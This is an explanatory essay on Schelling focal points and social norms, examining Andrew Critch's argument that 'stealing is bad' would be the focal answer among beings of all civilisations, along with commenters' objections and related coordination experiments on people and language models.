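# Whether a Widely Recognised but Unenforced Norm Can Be Focal Across the Cosmos

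## Focal points, norms and the question at issue

A focal point, or Schelling point, is the option people expect each other to pick when they want to make the same choice but cannot communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960 to explain how strangers coordinate without any agreement. Schelling himself applied it to civilisations trying to find each other by radio. Each must guess which frequency the other will use, and a conspicuous one, such as the 21-centimetre line of hydrogen, is a natural guess. According to *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018), a glossary for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, Schelling established such "magic frequencies" as a standard example of the concept.

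In the 2026 essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that a moral norm such as "stealing is bad" is focal among intelligent beings of all civilisations, whether or not they follow it. Whether that can be right depends on what "focal" and "norm" mean, and both words have a technical history.

### Pure coordination games

Suppose two players, A and B, each write down "heads" or "tails" without talking. Each receives 1 if the answers match and 0 if they differ. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

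| | B writes heads | B writes tails |
|---|---|---|
| A writes heads | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A writes tails | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In the table, both players writing heads is an equilibrium, because if either one alone switched to tails, that player's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Both writing tails is an equilibrium for the same reason. The mismatched cells are not equilibria, since either player could gain 1 by switching.

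So there are two equilibria with identical payoffs. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* that when a game has more than one equilibrium, the theory alone does not predict which will occur. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B writes heads. A's average payoff is then *p* for writing heads and 1 − *p* for writing tails, so A should write heads if *p* is above one half. But the table gives no value for *p*, and swapping the words "heads" and "tails" would leave every number in it unchanged. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that the only way of playing that treats all labels alike is to choose at random with equal chances. When there are *n* options, players who do so match with probability 1/*n*, which is half the time with a coin and one time in a hundred with the numbers from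 1 to 100.

Unequal prizes do not remove the difficulty. Even if matching on one option pays more than matching on another, a player has reason to choose either option only if they expect the other player to choose it. Real players find such games easy, and they do not always go for the largest prize. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, describe a game with four options, three worth 10 each to players who match on them and one worth 9. The most common choice is the 9, which is the only one of its kind, whereas two players who both want a 10 may well pick different ones.

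Schelling's best-known example has the same structure with many more options. Two people must meet in New York but have not agreed where. Every place in the city is an equilibrium, because if one of them is going there, the other does best to go there too. When Schelling informally asked people where they would go, they most often named Grand Central Station. Critch's version is set in Paris, and the expected answer is the Eiffel Tower at noon.

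### What people do when they try to match

Schelling's informal trials could not show whether people named the station because they were trying to match or because it was the first place that came to mind. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by putting the same open questions to two groups. Members of one group could answer however they wished. Members of the other were asked to give the same answer as an anonymous partner, drawn at random from the people in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, gives the percentages for the leading answers to four of the questions.

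| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2, daffodil 13.6, daisy 10.2 | rose 66.7, daisy 13.3, daffodil 6.7 |
| Any year | 1971 8.0, 1990 6.8, 2000 6.8 | 1990 61.1, 2000 11.1, 1969 5.6 |
| Any colour | blue 38.6, red 33.0, green 12.5 | red 58.9, blue 27.8 |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4, 2 10.2, 10 5.7, 1 4.5 | 1 40.0, 7 14.4, 10 13.3, 2 11.1 |

For flowers, the wish to match strengthened an existing preference. Choices of year were almost completely scattered among people answering freely, but a clear majority of those trying to match chose the same one. Two people drawn at random from the matching group would name the same year at least 39 percent of the time (0.611² + 0.111² + 0.056²), compared with between 2 and 6 percent in the other group. The results for colours and numbers are the most instructive because the leading answer changed. Red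 overtook blue, and the number 1, which fewer than one in twenty people chose freely, was chosen by two in five of those trying to match. An option can therefore be focal in a population that hardly ever picks it unprompted.

A player looking for a feature that everybody will notice and only one number has will soon arrive at 1, the first positive integer. Bardsley and Ule discuss two broader accounts of what such players are doing. On the individualist account, each player guesses how less sophisticated players will behave and responds to that guess. On the other, which economists call team reasoning, each player asks "What should we do?" and carries out their part of the answer. Bardsley and Ule cite a later experiment that counts against the simplest individualist account, in which people just predict what others find striking. The most common answers differed between people who had to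 guess what stood out to others and people who had to match each other. In their own test, Bardsley and Ule had two players each name a number from 1 to 10. If the players agreed, each won that number, and if not, each lost the larger one. Someone who expects a partner to choose at random should name 2 or 3, and a team reasoner should name 10. Team reasoning fitted the most common behaviour but left some of the variation unexplained.

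The matching effect has held up. In November 2025 Ballestero and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States twelve questions of the same kind. Two randomly chosen people gave the same answer 14 percent of the time when answering freely and 31 percent of the time when trying to match. In a further group, rewarded for giving different answers, agreement fell to 4 percent. Even when trying to match, people who shared a country and a language failed more than two-thirds of the time. But the questions allowed a great many answers. Matching is far easier when the only possible replies are "good" and "bad", because two people guessing at random already match half the time.

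How well people coordinate also depends on what they have in common. Ballestero and colleagues gave the same tasks to large language models and found that copies of a single model matched 72 percent of the time on average, while pairs of different models matched less often. Aharon and colleagues found that language models did worse than people on a set of questions first used in Nottingham. Some of the answers that stood out to people on those questions depended on subtle cultural context. A claim that something is focal therefore needs to specify for whom it is focal.

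### Common knowledge

Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Critch shows why this matters with two versions of the Paris meeting. In the first, you have lost your phone and computer, and you do not know whether your friend has sent directions or believes that you have read them. In the second, the networks are down across the city, and each of you knows that the other knows it. The Eiffel Tower is the best guess in both cases, but it is much safer in the second because your friend is certainly facing the same puzzle and knows that you are too.

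The endless levels have led some philosophers to doubt that focal points give anyone a reason to act. Geurts describes Margaret Gilbert's 1989 argument that an option's standing out is no reason to choose it. On this argument, I have a reason to choose it only if I expect you to, and you have one only if you expect me to, so the reasoning never gives either of us a reason to choose it. Geurts replies that this standard of rationality is too strict, because people reason to a limited depth and it is sensible for them to take each other's limits into account. The experiments support Geurts, at least about behaviour, since participants matched far more often than they would have by choosing at random.

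### Norms and pro tanto judgements

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes social norms as "the informal rules that govern behavior in groups and societies". In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, norms persist because people prefer to conform provided they believe both that others will conform, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation, and that others think one ought to conform, which is a normative expectation.

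A norm is more than a regularity in behaviour. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others. A norm is also more than a belief about what is right, since people's stated beliefs often fail to predict what they do. The encyclopedia's most awkward case for any simple definition is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 account of the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were then starving. They hunted alone so that nobody could oblige them to share the catch, and they went out of their way to avoid receiving gifts. Hardly anyone was sharing, yet this behaviour makes little sense unless a norm of sharing still influenced them. One could conclude that a norm can persist after people stop observing it, or that people who take such trouble to avoid breaking a rule are still indirectly following it.

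Scholars also disagree about the role of punishment. Some accounts surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy make sanctions central, because following a norm often means giving up a gain. The sociologist Talcott Parsons, by contrast, held that people who have fully internalised a norm feel guilt or shame at breaking it and need no outside penalty.

The norms in Critch's essay are pro tanto judgements, which count to some extent for or against an act without settling whether to do it. Someone who accepts that "stealing is bad" can still think it right to steal a boat to save a drowning child, because the rescue outweighs the reason against stealing.

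### Focal answers and focal conduct

The experiments above all study the answers people give. Nobody in Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's matching group had anything to lose by writing "red". Bardsley and Ule used only games that always pay both players the same amount, because unequal payoffs can create conflicts of interest. Moral norms matter most where interests conflict, so "focal" can mean two different things.

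A focal answer to a question is the one a population would give most often if everyone were trying to give the most common answer. Focal conduct is what agents choose to do, when their real interests are at stake, because they expect it of one another. Suppose that two neighbours each decide whether to respect the other's food store or steal from it, and that a thief gains *t* from a neighbour who does not steal back.

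| | B respects | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| A takes | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *t* is 2, the game has two equilibria, one in which both respect and one in which both take. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will respect A's store. Respecting earns A 3*q* on average, and taking earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so respecting is better whenever *q* is above one half. Mutual respect can then be focal, with each neighbour holding back because it expects the other to. If *t* is 4, taking earns more whatever B does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual respect is no longer an equilibrium in a single encounter.

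The focal answer is the same in both cases. If the neighbours could win a prize by matching their replies to "Is stealing good or bad?", both could write "bad", collect the prize and still steal from each other. The dispute over Critch's claim is partly about whether calling a norm focal means that people would choose it as the matching answer or that they would follow it.

### Recognition, adherence and enforcement

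Recognition, adherence and enforcement are three candidates for what a norm needs to be focal. Recognition is knowing that the norm is the focal answer in some population. Adherence is making a real effort to follow the norm. Enforcement is imposing costs on violators, or stopping them, because they violate the norm. In the neighbours' game, adherence affects *q*, the chance that the other neighbour will hold back, and enforcement affects the payoffs. When *t* is 4, a penalty of more than 1 for every theft makes respect the better choice whatever the other neighbour does. People easily confuse recognition with endorsement, which means saying to oneself or others that the norm is good, but an outsider can recognise a norm without endorsing it. Endorsement also differs from adherence, since a hypocrite endorses a norm without adhering to it.

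These conditions conflicted in the discussion that followed Critch's essay in 2026. Critch used the term "cosmic Schelling norm" for a focal answer of this kind among beings of all civilisations, and wrote that the idea does not assume that everyone adheres to the norm. Some commenters replied that a norm nobody follows is no real norm. Others objected that nothing protects the weak unless powerful agents enforce the norm on their behalf.

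## The cosmic focal answer and the argument for it

Critch's claim about stealing is a prediction about how beings would answer a type of question defined in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. The definition starts with any multiple-choice question Q, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", and any population P. Suppose every member of P answers Q separately, with little or no communication, and it is common knowledge that all of them are trying to give P's most common answer. The Schelling version of Q, written S(P,Q), is the question of which answer they would give most often. The answer to S(P,Q) is called the focal answer to Q in P.

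People may find S(P,Q) easier to answer than Q itself. Someone asked "Is Asia big?" without context may wonder what Asia is being compared with. If the task is to give the same answer as many other people, the doubt disappears, because the others will obviously say yes.

S(P,Q) is circular, since the right answer is whatever most members of P would say in reply to S(P,Q) itself. With two possible answers, the game has the same structure as writing "heads" or "tails", and the definition favours neither answer. Critch responds that the players can still reason about Q. A question about stealing gives them more to reason about than the two sides of a coin, and anything that makes them slightly favour one answer may be enough for them to coordinate on it.

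The focal answer also changes with P. One commenter on Critch's essay had lived in Paris for many years. They thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, from which France measures its road distances, and only then realised that tourists would go to the Eiffel Tower. When the commenter tried Google's Gemini model, it suggested the Tower in English and the square in French.

### The cosmic version

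The cosmic version of a question, C(Q), is S(G,Q), where G is a "cosmically general" population of intelligent beings from every plausible kind of civilisation. Members of G have no landmarks, history or language in common. They share only what any civilisation must have and the knowledge that the others are in the same position.

Even the words "good" and "bad" need equivalents that all of them would understand. Critch relies on the minimal observation that when people call a behaviour good, others tend to become more likely to do it, and when they call it bad, less likely. Any species whose members influence each other with signals could have labels that work this way, whatever else those labels mean to the species.

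C(Q) is a real question about a hypothetical game, much as "Would I drown if I fell off this cliff?" is a real question for someone standing safely at the top. No such game has taken place, and Critch does not suppose that it will. The imagined game includes common knowledge, the wish to match and the restriction to two answers, so it is no objection that civilisations scattered across the universe could never acquire common knowledge of anything. Critch's claim about the actual world concerns how beings would behave in that game.

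Critch argues that a focal answer almost always exists, because only an exact 50-50 split would prevent one, and such a split is very unlikely unless something pushes the population towards it. Being unsure which answer is more common is no reason to expect a tie. This is correct, but the existence of a focal answer does little by itself to help with coordination, because the size of the majority matters as much as which side it is on. If 50.1 percent of G would say "bad", then "bad" is the focal answer by definition, yet two members drawn at random would match with probability 0.501² + 0.499², or 0.500002, which is barely better than tossing coins. If 90 percent would say it, they would match 82 percent of the time. Critch allows that agreement might level off well short of 100 percent.

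### The participation effect

Critch's reason to expect a large majority comes from a third version of the Paris meeting, in which you, your friend and ten people picked at random from the world's population all try to go where the largest part of the group will go. Critch expects most readers to feel more confident in the Eiffel Tower with the ten strangers than without them, and gives two reasons why they should.

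One is statistical. Individual oddities cancel out as a group grows. If each person independently has a 60 percent chance of heading for the Tower, a majority will end up there about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11, and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

The other reason is a feedback loop. Crossing Paris takes time, so people who doubt that anyone will be at the Tower may not set out. Imagine that a fifth of the group will go regardless, another fifth will go if they expect at least a fifth of the group to be there, another if they expect two-fifths, and so on. If everyone knows this, everyone goes, but if the first fifth stays at home, so does everyone else. Critch calls this feedback between confidence and turnout the Schelling participation effect, and notes that it starts only when people's initial confidence is above some threshold.

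Critch suggests that, for a moral question, the nearest equivalent to walking somewhere is to stop thinking and commit to an answer. Suppose you believe you understand how 10 percent of respondents would reply, and nine in ten of those would say "bad". Then 9 percent of all respondents would say "bad" and 1 percent would not. If the remaining 90 percent split evenly, "bad" wins with 54 percent. Other respondents can make the same calculation, see that "bad" is slightly ahead and move towards it, which gives you more reason to do so too. Until they move, the lead is fragile, because it disappears if fewer than about 46 percent of the respondents you do not understand would say "bad".

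The Paris example also makes large numbers look more helpful than they would be in the cosmic case. A traveller in Paris knows roughly how people think and is unsure only about which people are in the group, and a larger group reduces that uncertainty. With G, the uncertainty is about how its members think, and adding more of them does not reduce it. If 60 percent of G would say "good" for reasons that nobody on Earth has thought of, a larger sample from G only makes it more certain that a human who guesses "bad" is wrong.

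Experiments support the more modest idea that trying to match can turn a weak option into a dominant one. The number 1, which had overtaken 7 when people tried to match, rose from 5.8 to 78.8 percent of replies when Ballestero and colleagues had language models try to match, and the letter "e" rose from fifth place to 50.1 percent. In their written reasoning, the models both predicted what the other player would find striking and looked for options with a unique feature. But copies of three of the sixteen models agreed less often when they were trying to match, in one case 79 percent of the time instead of 89.

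### The argument that stealing is bad

Critch needs a definition of stealing that does not depend on human property law, so that the question makes sense to all of G. Critch defines stealing as breaching the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem that can coordinate with others, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. An agent could be an animal, a nation or a program that manages data. Stable predation and parasitism do not count, because the parties can anticipate the pattern of control.

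The argument also relies on scale invariance. A scale-invariant norm helps groups survive and grow at every level, among individuals, among groups and among groups of groups. If respect for boundaries helps a village whose members practise it, it should also help a federation of villages that practise it towards one another. Critch reasons that civilisations with such norms should tend to become larger and so contribute more members to G. The norm can also specify that it applies at every scale, as in "it is good to have norms against stealing at all scales of organization".

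With these pieces in place, Critch argues in five steps:

1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad". Anything that has plans and resources needs some of its internal structure to stay stable. The chemical pathways in a bacterial cell must not interfere with one another too much, and computer processes that ignore each other's memory allocations can crash. So most civilisations, weighted by population, probably develop some pro tanto norm against stealing.
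2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good" as a civilisation's dominant and openly endorsed norm. Every part would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies from every other part, and long-term plans would suffer. The exceptions seem to be civilisations whose parts make no plans of their own, or those that use "stealing" to mean something else.
3. This asymmetry is itself easy to notice, because the argument in step 1 is short and general while the counterarguments need contrived circumstances.
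4. Players who are trying to match will expect one another to notice the asymmetry, so each has a reason to say "bad", and each can see that the others have the same reason.
5. Therefore "bad" is the most likely focal answer.

Critch calls the short argument in the first two steps the "base case" because the players' reasoning about one another needs a starting point. For every question, the definition of C(Q) specifies an enormous population of players who think about one another and want to match, so only the base case distinguishes stealing from other topics.

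Critch constructs a similar base case for trade that benefits both sides. The parts of a civilisation need to survive and grow for the whole to do so, and since no initial distribution of resources is likely to be ideal, some exchange almost always helps. Growth of the parts can harm the whole, as in cancer, but Critch points out that cancers tend to kill their hosts. Critch is less confident about whether it is good or bad to punish a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man, but guesses that the focal answer is "bad". Sex and maleness depend on the biology of one species, so a base case that all of G could recognise would be harder to find.

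The five steps need different kinds of support. Much of step 4 is true by stipulation, since the game includes the wish to match and common knowledge of it. The restriction to two answers also helps, because even a slight visible lean towards one gives the players a reason to choose it. The first two steps are claims about real civilisations, and all the evidence for them comes from cells, societies and machines on one planet. Step 3 is a claim about minds, and an argument that seems short to a human might seem long or strange to a being with different concepts.

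Step 4 also depends on the factual claim that the players will treat the asymmetry as the most obvious cue available. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of tests that place language models in game-theoretic situations, reports that models in a matching game with two options succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. When the experimenters shuffled the order of the options, performance fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, so the models had been relying partly on a different cue, position in the list. Critch's players might agree for equally shallow reasons, in which case their agreement would not be evidence about stealing.

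### When the simple argument gives the wrong answer

A short argument can mislead even when everyone who knows it finds it convincing. In Critch's example, the members of G answer a moral question directly, without trying to match each other, and divide as follows.

| Share of G | Direct answer | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | good | simple |
| 20 percent | bad | simple |
| 70 percent | good | complex |

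Someone who can follow only the simple reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good", although a poll of G would come out 80 to 20 for "good".

G's answer in the matching game depends on what the 70 percent know about each other. If they know that they are a majority, they can confidently say "good", and "good" is the focal answer whatever the other 30 percent do. Critch finds some support for this outcome in the assumption that more successful civilisations are better at understanding and selecting norms. Humans who had never thought of the complex reason would probably guess "bad" and be wrong.

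Suppose instead that each member of the 70 percent believes hardly anyone else could follow the complex reason. Each then expects the others to follow the simple reasons, and says "bad" to match them. "Bad" would be the focal answer even though four in five people think "good", much as the number 1 came first among language models that seldom picked it unprompted. The simple argument would then lead humans to the right reply to C(Q), but it would still be a poor guide to what G believes.

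A short argument makes a better base case because everybody is more likely to know it. A long argument can still prevail if enough beings understand it and know that the others do. Critch acknowledges that no one has ruled out a complex argument that would overturn the verdict on stealing, and that larger civilisations could examine arguments too long for humans to check. Critch speculates that an inductive proof over the lengths of arguments might one day settle some cases, but does not offer one. For now, the main reason to think that no argument would overturn the verdict is that simple attempts to construct one seem to fail.

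### Whether others would ask about stealing

Wei Dai doubted in the comments on Critch's essay that stealing would matter to everyone. When using AI agents to write software, Dai regularly terminates an agent that has gone in the wrong direction and takes back its resources. Dai imagined a whole civilisation of countless agents that work this way and all serve a central superintelligence. Its members might think "stealing is good", because asking permission wastes resources, or the issue might never come up. Dai concluded that the human norm against stealing depends on agents having different values and on limits to what a thief can do with the proceeds.

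This is partly an attack on step 2, since it describes a civilisation that could endorse stealing and thrive. Critch asked in response how often Dai intervenes. If an outside process takes over an agent's output at almost every step, the two are better treated as one larger agent, and moving resources within a single agent is not stealing. Another commenter added that today's coding agents have no resource boundaries to violate. These replies remove the counterexample only by placing it outside the definition of stealing.

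Dai then raised the more basic concern that beings who want to give matching answers must have the same question in mind, and that Critch seemed to have chosen stealing because it is so prominent in human morality. Critch replied that the idea came from working on a mathematical theory of agents and noticing that agents seem to last only where others tend to respect their boundaries. "Stealing" was the ordinary word for taking something out through such a boundary. Critch also pointed out that the shared question is part of the imagined game, so the argument does not assume that real civilisations are asking it.

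The second point is right, because C(Q) begins with Q and so nobody has to arrive at the question independently. But Dai's civilisation is still a problem for step 1. If civilisations of that kind are common or very large, most of G may have no norm against stealing and no experience of needing one. They could still say "bad" in the game if they found the case for it easier to see than the case for "good". The focal answer would reverse only if they leaned towards "good". If they were indifferent, the majority for "bad" would just be less secure.

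Anyone who wants to use these answers in practice still faces the serious difficulty of choosing the question, as have astronomers searching for alien signals. In *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, Wright (2020) looked for radio and light frequencies that any civilisation might guess. Wright began with the units that the physicist Max Planck derived from constants of nature around 1900 and believed would be meaningful to "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". Multiplying the Planck energy by powers of the fine-structure constant, a pure number close to 1/137, gives a series of frequencies that includes 26.158 gigahertz. But this method depends on several human choices that are easy to miss. Physicists write Planck's constant in two forms that differ by a factor of 2π, the fine-structure constant is defined using the electron's charge although quarks carry smaller charges,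 and another species might find half-integer powers more natural than whole ones. Changing any of these choices produces different frequencies.

Wright concluded that it is hard to tell which parts of physics are universal and which are accidents of how humans developed it, and that astronomers might do better to search for a series without assuming a particular spacing. A forced choice between "good" and "bad" avoids this problem for the answers, because there are only two, but the question can still be chosen and worded in many ways.

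### Stealing from insiders and from outsiders

Many societies have forbidden theft among their own members while raiding their neighbours. One commenter agreed that even such a society would give "bad" as the focal answer to Critch's question, but thought it would find the question unnatural because it combines two different things. The commenter preferred to split the question in two, expecting more natural agreement that stealing from the ingroup is bad and that stealing from the outgroup is good.

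The commenter therefore accepts step 5 but disputes what follows from it. Beings guided by "stealing is bad" will treat strangers very differently from beings guided by the split version.

Critch agreed that trying to split such questions is important but rejected the proposed answer about outsiders. Groups are themselves members of a larger system, which can flourish through trade or collapse through conflict, so stealing between groups is also stealing between members of a system. On this view, a society that prohibits theft only at home has understood the argument but stopped applying it too early. Critch conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from the outgroup or the ingroup, the focal answer might be "the outgroup", because groups interact less with outsiders than with their own members.

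Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether scale invariance holds, which is a factual question. There has to be a larger system whose survival depends on how the groups in it treat each other. Neighbouring villages and trading nations form such systems. Civilisations separated by great distances may not, and if they never affect each other, theft between them cannot harm a common enterprise. The commenter who had proposed splitting the question later called the argument from scale invariance plausible, but noted that law enforcement is harder at larger scales, which is partly why conflict between tribes or nations is harder to escape than conflict between individuals. The short argument is strongest for stealing within a functioning group. It extends to larger scales only if players know that the higher levels exist or expect each other to generalise from the lower ones.

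### Whether the definition contains the verdict

Critch defines stealing partly by a lack of permission and upset expectations, which already sound like faults. Critch raises the obvious objection that if stealing is harmful by definition, it is no discovery that beings everywhere would call it bad, and largely accepts it. The base case can be only slightly more than trivial, because the players must be able to count on one another to see it. For Critch, the interesting part is the reasoning about other players that turns this small asymmetry into a confident shared answer.

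The definition makes the answer "bad" safer but less informative. Most disputes about stealing concern whether a particular act counts, and the definition changes what those disputes are about without settling them. Under it, neither terminating a coding agent nor stable predation is stealing. A conqueror could argue that the conquered people had no boundaries worth recognising, or that after a century of tribute everyone knows what to expect. All parties could give "bad" as the focal answer and still disagree about every case they face. Critch says something similar about exceptions such as war and emergencies, on which the essay does not predict agreement.

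A related objection is that thieves often profit. Critch answers that an argument for "stealing is good" would have to work at many scales, and that an argument that one party gains by robbing another works at only one scale if a norm of robbery would leave the two worse off together. In the neighbours' game from the previous section, for example, a thief could gain 4 in a single encounter, but mutual taking left each side with 1 instead of 3. The short argument concerns what happens when everyone adopts the norm, so a being that took "good" to mean "profitable for the one who does it" would be answering a different question.

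### Who belongs to the population

Critch acknowledges the risk that appealing to the cosmic population might just project human intuitions onto imaginary aliens. To guard against this, Critch proposes asking what norms a civilisation needs in order to function at all, rather than what particular aliens might value. Critch also recommends looking for answers that conflict with local opinion, and speculates that one such answer is that it is good to acknowledge that AI systems might have experiences with moral value. Critch believes most people now disagree with this.

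This helps with the content of the norms but not with the membership of G. Critch sometimes describes G as real beings whose number and nature are unknown to us, and sometimes as a combination of hypothetical civilisations. If the members are real, there is a fact about who they are, even if nobody on Earth can discover it. But if G includes every plausible civilisation, its membership depends on what someone finds plausible, which makes projection possible.

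The argument also depends on how G is weighted. Suppose that 99 civilisations have a billion members each and one more has a trillion. The largest has 1 percent of the total if each civilisation gets one vote, but 91 percent if each being does. Critch generally counts beings, which favours populous civilisations and so supports the link between helpful norms and their share of G. The commenter who proposed splitting the question suspected that Critch's standard of success was "being a civilization like ours". The commenter thought that weighting G by resources would mean giving more room to bacteria and to singletons that have consumed their home planets. A singleton is a single agent that controls everything around it. It counts as one being but could hold an enormous share of resources, and it might have little use for norms that keep order among many independent parties.

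Conquest could also shape the population, since civilisations with aggressive norms might expand faster and come to outnumber the rest. Critch responds that threatening another civilisation to seize its resources is bad by the cosmic standard, for the same reasons as stealing. But this response doesn't address how many beings conquest has added to G. If conquerors made up most of G, the verdict on conquest could still be "bad", provided that they knew the short argument and expected each other to use it. Step 1 would no longer help to support that verdict, however, since it relies on most of the population already having a norm against such conduct.

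### Averaging over what beings take the population to be

Critch suggests a way to depend less on any one person's idea of G. The procedure starts with a distribution D over possible minds that someone considers cosmically general. The minds in D have their own ideas of what a general distribution looks like, and averaging those ideas gives a new distribution, D′, which is a kind of compromise among the members of D. Repeating the step with D′ gives D″, and so on. If the sequence converges, its limit will depend less on the initial choice of D. Critch speculates, with more than 50 percent confidence, that "stealing is bad" would remain the focal answer at each stage, provided that nobody rigs the starting distribution.

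A commenter worried that the sequence would converge on a strange distribution, because some agents may believe that they make up the whole population. Others assign these solipsists some weight but receive none in return, so the solipsists' share grows with each round of averaging. Suppose that D contains no solipsists, but that every other kind of mind assigns them 1 percent of the population. Each round then leaves the other minds with 99 percent of the weight they had before. They have about 98 percent of the total after two rounds, about 37 percent after a hundred, and less than 1 percent after five hundred. In the limit, the solipsists have all the weight. Assigning them one part in a thousand, or in a million, would only delay this result.

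Critch replied that solipsism is not a scale-invariant norm, because civilisations do better when their members at least behave as if they know that others exist and do useful things. This is a good reason to expect few solipsists in a realistic starting distribution. But the averaging can still favour them, because after the first step the weight of minds depends on which minds include which others in their picture of the population, not on how well they survive.

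Critch's wording suggests a repair. The procedure is supposed to average the *cosmically general* distributions that minds are considering, and a distribution with one member is not general. Excluding such distributions would stop the drift in the simple model, but someone would have to decide how general a distribution must be, and agents who count only their close relatives or copies would raise a milder form of the same problem. The problem affects the first few rounds much less than the limit. If the other minds give solipsists little weight, D′ and D″ will look much like D, and Critch's guess about stealing could well be right for them. In the limit, the matching game does not favour any answer, because an agent who is the whole population matches everyone whichever answer it gives.

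## Recognition as enough to make a norm focal

Critch's argument about stealing relied partly on the estimate that most civilisations have some norm against it. Elsewhere in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch suggests that a norm can be the focal answer even if hardly anyone follows it. Suppose about 1 percent of the cosmic population adheres to some extent to "X is good" and gains a little from it, while about 99 percent adhere to no such norm and almost nobody adheres to "X is bad". If it is fairly easy to work out that "X is good" helps civilisations more than "X is bad" does, then "perhaps that could be enough" to make "X is good" the focal answer.

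This case is a weaker test of the argument than it looks, because the few adherents are all on the same side. A player who ignored the argument and counted followers would find 1 percent for "good" and none for "bad", and would reach the same answer as a player who used the argument. In a stricter test, 1 percent would follow "X is good" and 2 percent would follow "X is bad", so the argument and the count would support different answers.

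Critch gave a harder example in the comments, in which most people broke the norm. Where Critch grew up, most people in some communities had sex before marriage. Yet if a survey had asked them whether premarital sex was good or bad, and told them to give the same answer as everyone else, they would have written "bad" and been confident that the others had too. The example comes from memory and nobody ran the survey, but many readers will know a community like it.

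### The argument step by step

If recognising a norm means knowing that it is the focal answer, the claim that recognition is enough is trivial, because nobody can know this unless it is true. The substantive claim is that a norm can become the focal answer without being followed, endorsed or enforced, as long as people have some other way to work out what the others will say. The argument for this claim has four premises.

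1. A norm is focal in a population if it is the answer that members would most often give when all of them are trying to give the most common one.
2. A player who wants only to match should give the answer they expect from the others, whatever they themselves believe or do.
3. Players can form this expectation without observing one another's conduct, for instance from a short argument or from a teaching that all of them have heard.
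4. Enough players have this information and expect one another to use it.

It follows that a norm can be focal even if few people follow it, few sincerely approve of it and nobody punishes violations.

Premise 1 is a stipulation about focal answers, and someone who uses "focal" for conduct will reject it. Premise 2 follows from the payoffs. If a thief expects 80 percent of the others to say "bad", he should expect "bad" to match a randomly chosen player 80 percent of the time and "good" to match 20 percent of the time. The same is true for an honest player. The premise would fail if answers had other consequences, for example if a thief feared that condemning theft would invite awkward questions, but the imagined game excludes them.

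Premises 3 and 4 are factual claims. Critch compares the cosmic case to non-Christian Americans, who may recognise certain Christian values as the American focal answers to some moral questions without following or endorsing them. This supports premise 3 for human societies. But non-Christian Americans learned what to expect by living among people who openly endorse Christian values and sometimes act on them. Members of the cosmic population have no such experience of each other, so they would have to form their expectations from the argument alone.

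### Saying, knowing, endorsing and adhering

Wei Dai doubted that a focal answer of this kind deserves to be called a norm, since a dictionary defines a norm as a principle that is binding on the members of a group. In response, Critch distinguished four sets of beings:

- those who say that "stealing is bad" is the cosmic focal answer;
- those who know this with high confidence;
- those who endorse "stealing is bad" being the cosmic norm;
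- those who adhere to the norm, meaning that they make some real general effort to avoid stealing.

A being can belong to one of these sets without belonging to the others. A thief may know the focal answer and go on stealing, and people often follow norms they do not endorse. *Diagnosing Norms*, a chapter of Cristina Bicchieri's book *Norms in the Wild*, describes a mother who beats her child because the parents around her beat theirs and would look down on her if she did not. She might not like to punish so harshly, but she follows the local norm.

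By Critch's definition, the focal answer depends only on what players would say, so a norm could be focal without anyone recognising it. Suppose that every player is 55 percent sure that "bad" is ahead. All of them will say "bad", so it will be the unanimous answer even though none of them is confident that it is ahead. Recognition makes a focal answer useful, because a being that knows the answer can rely on others to give it.

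Since the cosmic game is imaginary, most of the cosmic population may never have thought about the question. The norm might therefore be widely recognisable without being widely recognised.

Critch answered Dai's doubt about the word "norm" by using it for a type of statement. In this sense, a recommendation to eat a little uranium in applesauce every Tuesday afternoon is a norm with effectively no adherents, and "stealing is good" is a norm with few. Critch added that almost every cosmic norm probably has some adherents. This usage is consistent, but it makes it very easy for a statement to count as a norm. Since "stealing is good" is also a norm, "stealing is bad" must get whatever importance it has from being the focal answer.

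### Unfollowed norms in human societies

Researchers who study human norms usually mean something more demanding by "norm", but some of their accounts also allow a norm to exist while people break it. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) imagines the last person left alive on Earth. A broken chair would still exist in that world, but a norm of telling the truth would not, because a norm exists only as long as people collectively believe that it does. By contrast, Critch's cosmic answer could exist even if no group of beings had any beliefs about it, because it depends on how they would respond in an imagined game.

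Bicchieri's account centres on conditional preferences. A preference here is a disposition to choose something in a given situation, which is different from liking it. Someone who loves chocolate ice cream but is allergic to it prefers vanilla. A preference for following a social norm is conditional on expecting others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and to approve of following it (a normative expectation). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people comply when they have both this preference and these expectations.

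If the beliefs disappear, people may stop complying even though the preference remains. Bicchieri notes that "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse under a social norm. People who say this might all be willing to pay if they thought others were paying. Their norm still exists, even though nobody currently follows it.

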